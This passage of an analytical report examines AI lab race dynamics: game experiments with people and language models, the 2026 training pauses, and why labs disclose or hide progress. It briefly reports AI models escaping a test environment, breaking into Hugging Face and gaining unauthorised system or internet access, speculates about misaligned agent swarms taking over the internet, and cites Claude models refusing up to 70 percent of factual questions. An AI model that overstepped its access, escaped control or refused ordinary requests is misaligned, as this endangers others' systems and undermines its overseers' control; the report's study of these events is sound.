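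Players' habits may hide how their position in the race affects them. Unsafe moves are faster, so people who like making them tend to end up in front, and leaders can look reckless even if leading makes people more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han looked at position only after their planned tests had found nothing, and they warn that their estimates don't show cause and effect. To measure the effect of falling behind, researchers would have to choose at random who is behind.

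The rules also give players who are behind a reason to choose Unsafe. A player who can't catch up earns more in every round by choosing Unsafe and doesn't risk a setback, because setbacks happen only to winners. For a similar reason, weak teams in *Racing to the Precipice* take the most risk when each team knows only its own capability. A lab that has fallen behind has more to lose than these players did if an accident with its own system could still ruin it.

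### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave this game to seven AI models, with the same points, the same 1.5-to-1 advantage in speed and the same three caps. The models differed far more from one another than people did between treatments:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
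| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models also responded differently to risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time at the 10 percent cap and 54 percent of the time at the 90 percent cap. Claude Opus 5 went from almost always choosing Unsafe to almost never choosing it. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time, whatever the cap.

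GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but it played differently from people. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the races into 11 groups with similar sequences of moves. All 11 included races played by people, but more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. The rival's last move best predicted the next choice of both people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's.

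In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33 percent of its decisions when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the order reversed, with rates of 50 percent when last and 63 percent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that habit explains this too, since a model that often chooses Unsafe will often be in front. In the two-player game, changing the executive from very cautious to very bold raised the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Language models' predictions of how labs would behave would therefore mostly reflect how the prompt described the labs.

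It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time.

People didn't behave as theory predicted either. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players gradually copy whichever simple strategies earn more. Pham and colleagues report that, with its standard settings, the model predicts 99 percent Unsafe choices at the lowest cap, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. The model came close to the human results only when the researchers added a lot of randomness and made players respond very weakly to payoffs. The race models in earlier sections assume that labs respond to payoffs exactly, so their predictions about real labs may be just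 as far off.

### The experiment that nobody ran

Neither experiment tested the central claim that uncertainty about rivals makes races worse, because neither varied what players knew about their rivals. Everyone could see their rival's progress and its move in the last round, but not its current move. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time, so a race doesn't need secrecy.

A test would need to separate the effect of knowing a rival's position from the effect of seeing its conduct. This is difficult because a player who sees the rival's position in every round can work out its moves. The researchers could give one player in each pair a random head start and tell only some pairs how big it was. They could then create four groups by showing the rival's moves to half of the informed pairs and half of the uninformed ones. Because luck decides who starts behind, players' habits can't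 explain the results. A setback should also cost both players their earnings, as an AI disaster might.

The four views of uncertainty between labs predict different results:

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Labs misjudge each other | Revealing the head start reduces Unsafe choices, above all among players who had feared a closer rival |
| Knowing positions is dangerous | Revealing the head start increases Unsafe choices when it is small |
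| Labs would race anyway | Neither kind of information changes much |
| Seeing a slowdown is what matters | Revealing the moves reduces Unsafe choices, and revealing the head start changes little |

Asking players to guess the head start before they chose, and paying them for accuracy, would show whether mistaken beliefs were behind their choices. If the effects were as small as the difference between the lowest cap and the others, each group would need about 145 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting them. That is nearly 1,200 people, more than three times as many as finished the original experiment. The players would still be strangers playing for a few pounds, but the study would be cheap compared with almost any other way of getting evidence on this question.

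### Role-playing games

In Intelligence Rising, a game that began in 2018, teams play governments (such as the United States and China) and companies (such as Microsoft and Baidu) trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent interviewer followed a fixed procedure to ask the three people who had run the games what patterns they had noticed.

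They said the companies generally ended up racing. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams often reached the goal at about the same time, and a losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Companies usually cooperated only when a government made them, for instance by nationalising them. Even when teams agreed to slow down, trust was hard to establish and deception was common.

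Theft of AI models or secret methods was one of the most common events in any game. Players put effort into finding out what their rivals had, and could use what they stole to catch up. A real lab that wants to know where a rival stands may likewise prefer stealing its secrets to asking for an honest report.

These games are richer than the experiments because players can talk, make deals and cheat, but they are weaker evidence about causes. The organisers designed the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it's not surprising that races broke out. The findings also rest on what three organisers remembered, and no group played the same game with better information about its rivals.

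### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The pauses gave their rivals a chance to respond.

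| Lab | What it paused | For how long | When it said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | 18 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | From late September to 1 October | September; it announced the restart on 23 October |

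The details about August come from the labs' own accounts: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic also stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic's training pause was smaller than OpenAI's.

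OpenAI's September pause was broader and followed another incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted eleven days at most. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), before resuming training OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

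### How rivals responded

On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A week later, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented this as a public split between the two companies, but added that "neither is stopping".

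Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, was probably holding back part of its own training in mid-August, even though it appeared to have declined to slow down. It disclosed this only on 31 August, so anyone at OpenAI who relied on public statements in mid-August would have thought Anthropic was slowing down less than it was. OpenAI was no quicker to disclose its own two-week pause. Its August post describes the pause as already over, so a rival willing to pause alongside it heard too late to do so. The largest run stayed on hold for another ten days, and many other Astra training and testing jobs stayed paused until they met stricter security rules.

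Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found its own three cases. Anthropic paused work after finding them. OpenAI's openness thus led Anthropic to slow down, but the disclosure was about a danger both labs faced, not about how far ahead OpenAI was.

Some companies that were behind didn't do everything they could to catch up. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were content to let others lead. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit when one of these rivals wins. In the race models' terms, their enmity is low, and they respond to being behind as those models would predict.

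The leading labs kept developing models throughout. The flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in November were close enough that none of the three had obviously fallen behind because of the summer's pauses. Anthropic then delayed its next pretraining run until at least January, while OpenAI called for shared limits on the pace of development.

### Why the pauses settle little

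If the labs were in an assurance game, a pause by one should have encouraged the others to slow down, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the others should have pressed on. The events of August fit either game, because both labs had reasons to pause that didn't depend on what the other did. Each had just learned that its models could break into other companies' computers. OpenAI's own safety policy also committed it to pausing once a model reached the critical level of hacking ability, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

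OpenAI may also have paused for reasons other than safety. Siegler lists reasons that cynics suspected, including a wish to cut spending before selling shares to the public and a shortage of computing power. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A rival that suspected any of these reasons would have learned little from the pause about whether OpenAI would hold back against its own interests.

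The pauses were also too small to have visible effects. In August neither lab announced a halt to pretraining. The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 16 points a year, so even a complete stop of two weeks would set a lab back by only about 0.6 points. Epoch AI's margin of error for a single leading model is about plus or minus six points. Nobody outside the labs could have detected a rival speeding up or slowing down by a similar amount in response.

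A rival also could not change course in two weeks. Labs plan large training runs and releases months ahead, and they can hold a finished model for months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. A competitor's releases in August or September mostly reflected decisions it had made before it heard of any pause, so they are not evidence that it was taking advantage of one.

Anthropic's delay to January is a somewhat better test. It affects pretraining and lasts at least six weeks, and Anthropic told its rivals about it before it was over. Rivals have time to postpone a run of their own or bring one forward. But pretraining schedules are secret, so outsiders may see no sign of which they chose until they release models in 2027.

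## Why labs may not tell the truth about their progress

A lab could remove much of its rivals' uncertainty by announcing how advanced its models are and when it will train the next one. But its rivals would have to believe the announcement, and they know the lab has reasons to mislead them. Investors, customers, regulators and competitors all hear the same announcement, and the lab may want each group to think something different.

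### Who gains from which impression

Leading labs have reasons to exaggerate their progress. Investors pay more for a company that is ahead, and good researchers would rather work there. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should read the documents accompanying new models as advertising. Exaggeration may also discourage competitors, since rivals in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model compete less when they learn that they are far apart.

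But news of a rival's progress can make a lab hurry. In late 2022, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, according to *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Altman told employees to speed up a competing product, and the company released ChatGPT two weeks later.

In September 2026, OpenAI spent millions of dollars and used about 10,000 AI agents to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous group of hard problems in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that it did so after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved one. The rumours were premature, according to Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, which says a New York mathematician and a collaborator at Anthropic had only been close to a solution.

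A leader might therefore prefer to look less advanced than it is. This is especially true of states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that will soon gain a decisive advantage from AI, and a rival that must decide beforehand whether to start a preventive conflict. The leader knows whether it would use the advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty, but the rival doesn't. A leader that couldn't prove its restraint would be safer if the rival didn't know how close it was. A company has less to fear, but if it describes its models as dangerously capable, it gives lawmakers a reason to restrict them. (Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for regulation anyway.)

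The position of a lab that is behind is more complicated. In the six-month example, a leader decides whether to take a safety step that will cost it first place if the follower is close. These are the follower's expected payoffs:

| Follower's true position | Leader takes the step | Leader rushes |
|---|---|---|
| More than six months behind | 19 | 16 |
| Less than six months behind | 95 | 16 |

Every follower wants the leader to take the step, so every follower would claim to be far behind. A close follower gains most from this lie, because it finishes first if the leader believes the claim. The leader therefore learns nothing from the message, just as governments in an arms race may learn nothing when they all claim to be peaceful.

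The same follower wants its investors to think it has nearly caught up, since they may otherwise refuse to pay for its next model. It can't tell the public both stories, so a follower that is short of money may boast even though this alarms the leader.

### How claims compare with measurements

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its model, puts the model's reasoning "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best in the world. This is unusually frank for a launch document. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4 in April and estimated the gap at about eight months. V4 looked about two months behind when judged only by the scores DeepSeek chose to report.

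DeepSeek hadn't invented those scores. CAISI reproduced its result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. V4 did worse on tests that DeepSeek's report left out:

| Test | In DeepSeek's report | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% |
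| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 32% | 46% |

CAISI is part of a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly. Its estimate is also close to Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats even DeepSeek's own figure as broadly consistent with a seven-month American lead. DeepSeek's prose gave a fairer picture than its tables did.

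Anthropic seems to have erred in the other direction. METR thinks the company's public risk report in August understated how much its research was accelerating.

### Why silence might give a lab away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that the truth may come out even if nobody has to disclose it. Suppose three labs have models that score 90, 60 and 30. Investors know the three scores but not which lab has which, and every lab wants to look as advanced as possible. Any lab can prove its score for free, and investors notice if it doesn't.

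If all three stay silent, investors value each lab at the average, 60. The best lab can get a higher valuation by proving its 90, so it does. Investors then value each of the two silent labs at 45, the average of 60 and 30, which gives the middle lab a reason to prove its 60. Everyone then knows that the last lab has 30, although it has disclosed nothing.

Economists call this process unravelling. It works only if disclosure is free and the audience knows that the silent party has something to disclose, according to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), which reviews the theory. AI labs seldom meet either condition.

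### Where the unravelling stops

If proof costs 20, perhaps because the lab has to hire auditors, the best lab still discloses, since it keeps 70 instead of the 60 it would get by staying silent. The middle lab would keep 40 if it disclosed and gets 45 if it doesn't, so it stays silent, and investors can no longer tell it from the worst lab. If proof costs more than 30, even the best lab stays silent.

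An AI lab's biggest loss from disclosing its progress is likely to be the secrets it gives away. Outsiders may not believe a surprising score unless they can see how the lab achieved it, and those details would help its rivals. The best lab has the most to lose. Suppose disclosure costs it 35 and costs the others nothing. The best lab then stays silent, and the middle lab has no reason to speak because investors already value it at 60. They also value the worst lab at 60, which is twice its real score.

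A larger reward for being ahead wouldn't necessarily make labs more open, because the secrets they would reveal also become more valuable. In the model from *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), firms disclose just as often as before if the rewards and costs of disclosure grow by the same proportion.

Openness also exposes labs to legal risk. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the main US antitrust law, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. Their complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives to say less about their plans.

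Unravelling also stops if outsiders don't know whether a lab has a result to disclose. Suppose a lab's next model is equally likely to score 90, 60 or 30, but there is a 50% chance that the lab hasn't finished it. A lab with a 90 or a 60 discloses its score, while a lab with a 30 stays silent and can't be told apart from one that hasn't finished. The expected score of a silent lab's model is 52.5, so outsiders overestimate the lab with a 30. The economist Ronald Dye described this problem in 1985.

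A lab's silence is even more ambiguous when the lab might be hiding a model because it is too capable. Parekh relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. A rival that sees no new release can't tell whether the lab has no better model or has one that worries its own staff.

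*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a race in which firms make an intermediate discovery before the final one and can hide the intermediate one. Firms may delay announcing it. After a certain time no firm announces it, so a rival's silence late in the race doesn't indicate that the rival is stuck.

Audiences may also fail to penalise companies that don't disclose risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies report the risks of AI, finds that most of them don't publicly acknowledge any. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether a silent company manages its risks well or doesn't manage them. The few companies that do disclose risks get little credit and may attract criticism.

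These examples assume that labs want to look advanced. But the follower in the six-month example wants to look weak to the leader, so the unravelling would have to start with the lab that is furthest behind. That lab would gladly prove how weak it is, but it has no good way to do so. A lab can prove that it has a strong model by letting people use it, but showing them a weak model doesn't prove that it has nothing better.

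### How a lab can mislead with true results

The three-lab example also gives each lab a single score, while real labs choose which of dozens to publish. Suppose a model trails its rival by five points on average, but the gap varies from test to test with a standard deviation of five points. The model will beat its rival on about one test in six, so a lab that runs 20 tests can expect to have about three genuine wins to publish.

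*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later DeepSeek model, states that the model beat two leading American models on a coding test called Deep-SWE. It solved 74.2 percent of the problems, against 74.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a narrow win on one test is weak evidence of which model is better overall.

Comparisons of labs' revenue can also be misleading, even if neither lab's figure is false. OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic overstates its revenue by billions of dollars, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic counts everything that customers pay, including the share it later passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what it keeps after paying Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 and the partner's share is $30, Anthropic's method gives $100 in revenue and OpenAI's gives $70. Anthropic says it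 follows established accounting practice.

An audience can discount the results a lab chooses to report if it knows how many tests the lab ran, but it usually doesn't know that number. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms have more to gain from seeming trustworthy than from giving people evidence they can check.

### Why rivals may ignore a sincere warning

Labs also need to believe each other about danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes two labs that each have a private system for detecting when a serious risk is near. Each lab decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

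The labs can get stuck in what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. They set the level of risk at which they would act too high, because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. (Hysteresis means that what a system does now depends on its past.)

Suppose a safety project would spare a lab a loss of 100 if a warning is true. Doing the project means a loss of 10 for each lab if both do it, but a loss of 40 for a lab that does it alone, because that lab falls behind. A lab whose rival is racing will start the project only if it thinks the warning is at least 40 percent likely to be true. If both labs have already started, each will continue unless it thinks that probability is below 10 percent. So if both put the probability at 30 percent, they will keep doing whichever they both began with, racing or the safety project.

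The paper's other result concerns labs that share only their most alarming evidence. A lab might do this to frighten its rival into slowing down. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new training method is dangerous. A test raises the alarm 80 percent of the time if the method is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it is safe. If the lab honestly reports one alarm, the rival should raise its estimate of the danger to 67 percent.

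Suppose the lab ran ten independent tests of this kind and mentioned only one that indicated danger. Even if the method were safe, there would be a 65 percent chance of at least one such result, so the rival should put the probability of danger at only 28 percent. If the rival can't tell whether the lab ran one test or ten, and thinks the two equally likely, its estimate should be 37 percent. A rival that needed to be at least half sure before acting would then ignore the warning, even if the lab had run only one test and reported it honestly.

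As a remedy, the paper suggests that rivals should be nearly able to verify the evidence themselves. This is hardest when one lab is far ahead, because it may see a danger in its own models that nobody else can reproduce yet.

A lab may dismiss a rival's warning as marketing. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview made "a striking leap" on many tests, and the company's claims about the model's hacking ability alarmed governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. In August OpenAI warned that one of its own models might have critical hacking abilities. This suggests that such a warning can be more than advertising, though it doesn't prove Anthropic was right about Mythos.

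A warning may fail even when everyone believes it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a limited disaster does little to slow the race unless it changes the players' payoffs, for example through new liability rules. It can even speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, because winning then looks like the best way to prevent a worse disaster.

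### Distrust between the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic. The journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for his *Atlantic* article about the split. According to 龙's Chinese summary of that article, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei had begun keeping a record of times he believed Altman had misled him. In one case, Altman sent him a list of customers approved to test GPT-3, and Amodei said he later found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned.

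Amodei and Altman also disagreed over OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead. When OpenAI negotiated a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei wanted to make sure Microsoft couldn't veto a merger with such a project. Altman told him Microsoft wouldn't agree. People who know both men told Roose that the two now despise each other.

The hostility has continued in public and in private. Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* reports that Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to colleagues in early 2026. These accounts come largely from insiders, many of whom have taken sides. Mint also reports that Anthropic's staff describe its brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, so the company has a commercial interest in making OpenAI look untrustworthy.

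This distrust makes it harder for labs to reach an agreement. Some employees of both labs want their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site that cites Reuters, but suspicion between the two chief executives makes this difficult. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that trust each other too little race forever even if both would be willing to stop. Murgia notes that Anthropic cited a lack of faith in unilateral promises as one reason for weakening its pledge to halt or withhold models it couldn't make safe.

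*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September Altman supported Amodei's call for a slower pace and said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside. But two months later, when an interviewer asked him whether Anthropic's development was safe, Altman replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." He added that a race "in the fog of war" was a bad thing (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

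### What makes a statement credible

Labs can believe each other's claims without trusting each other's leaders if a lab would lose more by lying than it would gain. Suppose that looking careful is worth 10 points to any lab. With a six-week delay, a pretender loses 12 points, but a sincere lab loses only 6 because it values the extra safety work. Only the sincere lab will delay, so its rivals can tell from the delay that it is sincere. If both labs can make up half of the lost time, the losses fall to 6 and 3. The pretender then delays too, and rivals can't tell from a delay which lab is sincere.

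Anthropic's delay lies somewhere between these cases. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time, but not all. He also says dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Moving so many people would be expensive for a company that only wanted to look careful, but outsiders can't easily confirm the moves. Investors didn't obviously object. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 percent on the day of the announcement, though they were recovering from a fall the week before.

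An outside check can make a lab's claim believable even when the lab could easily have lied, provided the checker decides what to look at. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 were informative because DeepSeek hadn't chosen them. CAISI could run them because DeepSeek had released the model. Checking an unreleased model requires access to the lab, like the access an embedded evaluator would have.

Large enough penalties for false statements can also deter a lab. If a false claim adds $1 billion to a lab's value and has a one in ten chance of being exposed, the penalty must be above $10 billion to make the lie unprofitable. Better checks would allow smaller penalties. If the chance of exposure rose to one in two, anything above $2 billion would be enough. Anthropic has faced a greater risk of penalties since it listed its shares in November, because investors can sue a public company that misleads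 them. But they would struggle to show that a phrase like "a striking leap" was false, and a misleading statement about a training schedule may not affect the share price.

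## How labs could show their progress without giving away secrets

A lab can correct a rival's mistaken belief about its progress without revealing all its secrets, though some disclosures would give away much more than others. When OpenAI published its log-perplexity scores in November 2026, competitors learned roughly how good its internal models were at the end of pretraining, but not how OpenAI had made them.

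| What a lab could share | What rivals might get right as a result | Help to a rival trying to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level | Where the lab is now | Small, though it shows what is possible |
| Speed of progress | Where the lab will be in a year | Small, unless the reasons come with it |
| Safety findings | How dangerous the technology is | Sometimes large |
| Incidents | How dangerous it is, and how careful the lab is | Small |
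| Methods | Very little about position | Large |

Even a result published without the method behind it can help a competitor by showing that an approach works. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model when it released an early version in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model by November. It's hard to know how much OpenAI's example helped DeepSeek.

Safety findings are the hardest to classify, because sharing them can also help rivals build better products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide a model's training, came partly out of safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017. Five years later it was the main training method behind ChatGPT.

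A lab can reveal how fast it is improving without revealing all its secrets. METR's November report on Anthropic gave the company's rate of improvement, but Anthropic removed much of the explanation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the rate at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. If the rate did double, a rival that assumed the old rate would underestimate six months of Anthropic's work by six months of progress at the old rate. The error would be under two months if the true figure is 1.3, and a year if it is 3. The report therefore narrows the range a rival has to consider, but the rival still doesn't know the exact rate or Anthropic's starting point.

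### What labs publish and what they tell governments

When labs release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its test results and safeguards. Everyone sees the card at once, but a rival learns nothing from it about the months before the release. Some cards are late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

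Anthropic's risk reports go further because they cover models in internal use, but the public version can mislead readers without containing a false sentence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A rival that read the public version could reasonably have assumed a factor of 1.3.

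An outsider who reads both the full and public versions of a lab's report can catch problems that the public version hides. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed an earlier Anthropic report using five passages missing from the public text and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark which of its conclusions rested on evidence that readers couldn't see. Reviews like this are cheap and protect secrets well, but the lab still writes the report that the outsider checks.

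Labs give governments some information that their rivals don't see. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. The office keeps this information confidential and will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. The median lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks, so a lab can't learn from a yearly summary without names whether it is ahead.

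Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. This reveals something about a lab's position in the race, but all the leading labs passed that threshold long ago. An October 2023 order by President Biden went further and required labs to tell the US government about training runs under way or planned. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

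These reports could help rivals indirectly if a regulator used them to stop a reckless lab, since the others would have less to fear. But each lab reports on itself, so a lab that distrusts a competitor has little reason to find that competitor's report reassuring.

### What labs tell one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats to their systems, and capabilities of concern. A member can warn the others privately long before it would be willing to tell the public.

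Such warnings are more useful for judging danger than for judging how far along each lab is. But a lab that reports a worrying new capability also reveals that it has a model with that capability, so it may not report the models its rivals most want to know about. The arrangement is voluntary, and outsiders can't see what members send or how quickly they send it.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes.

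A rival lab is competent to test a model and has a motive to look hard, but it also has a motive to exaggerate what it finds. This exercise left out the models that mattered most for judging which lab was ahead. The results didn't cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had released nearly three weeks before they came out. Testing by rivals also depends on goodwill between the labs. That same month, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

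### An intermediary that passes on only part of what it knows

Labs might show more to a neutral body that promised to repeat very little of it. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes one version, in which several labs share an auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. One candidate is the US government's CAISI, which, under its earlier name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to test their models before release.

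Cryptography could help labs compare their progress privately. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires can find out which of them is richer without revealing how much money either has. Two labs could compare scores in the same way. But the method doesn't stop a lab from entering a false score, so someone would still have to test the models.

A coarse finding can also alarm labs. Suppose there are three labs, each with an independent 20 percent chance of having built a model above some threshold, and the intermediary announces that at least one of them has. A lab with such a model learns nothing about its rivals. For a lab without one, the chance that a particular rival has passed the threshold rises from 20 to 56 percent. Only the labs that are behind learn about their rivals, and they may speed up in response. If the intermediary announces that no lab has passed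 the threshold, all three can relax a little.

The intermediary could instead advise the leader on whether to take its safety step. In the six-month example, the leader skips the step because it sees a 30 percent chance that the follower is close, and it would take the step only if that chance were below 19.7 percent. In 1,000 such races, the follower would be far behind in 700 and close in 300. The intermediary examines both labs and recommends the step in all 700 races where the follower is far behind, and in 170 of the other 300, chosen at random. The leader knows this rule. When it hears the recommendation, it can calculate that the follower is close in 170 cases out of 870, or 19.5 percent, so it takes the step.

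| What the leader learns | Average risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 80 | 16 |
| The true gap | 9.5% | 90.5 | 18.1 |
| Only the recommendation | 7% | 80.1 | 31.5 |

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the general method. It involves no lying, because everyone knows the rule, and here it is safer than silence or full disclosure. But the leader gains almost nothing from it and, given a choice, would ask for the true gap or try to find it out some other way, so a government might have to impose the scheme. The percentages come from an invented example, and if the intermediary misjudged the leader's limit, the leader might ignore its advice.

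### The 2026 call to pace the frontier

Interest in outside evaluators grew out of a wider effort to slow the industry down. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for tools that could slow automated AI research but did not endorse a slowdown at any particular time. Schulman added that he would like labs to start designing such tools themselves before the government got involved.

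Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that two things had changed his mind about slowing down: AI was speeding up the development of more AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

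Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading lab would give embedded evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever other labs did, and called it the key to verifying any promise to limit the rate of progress.

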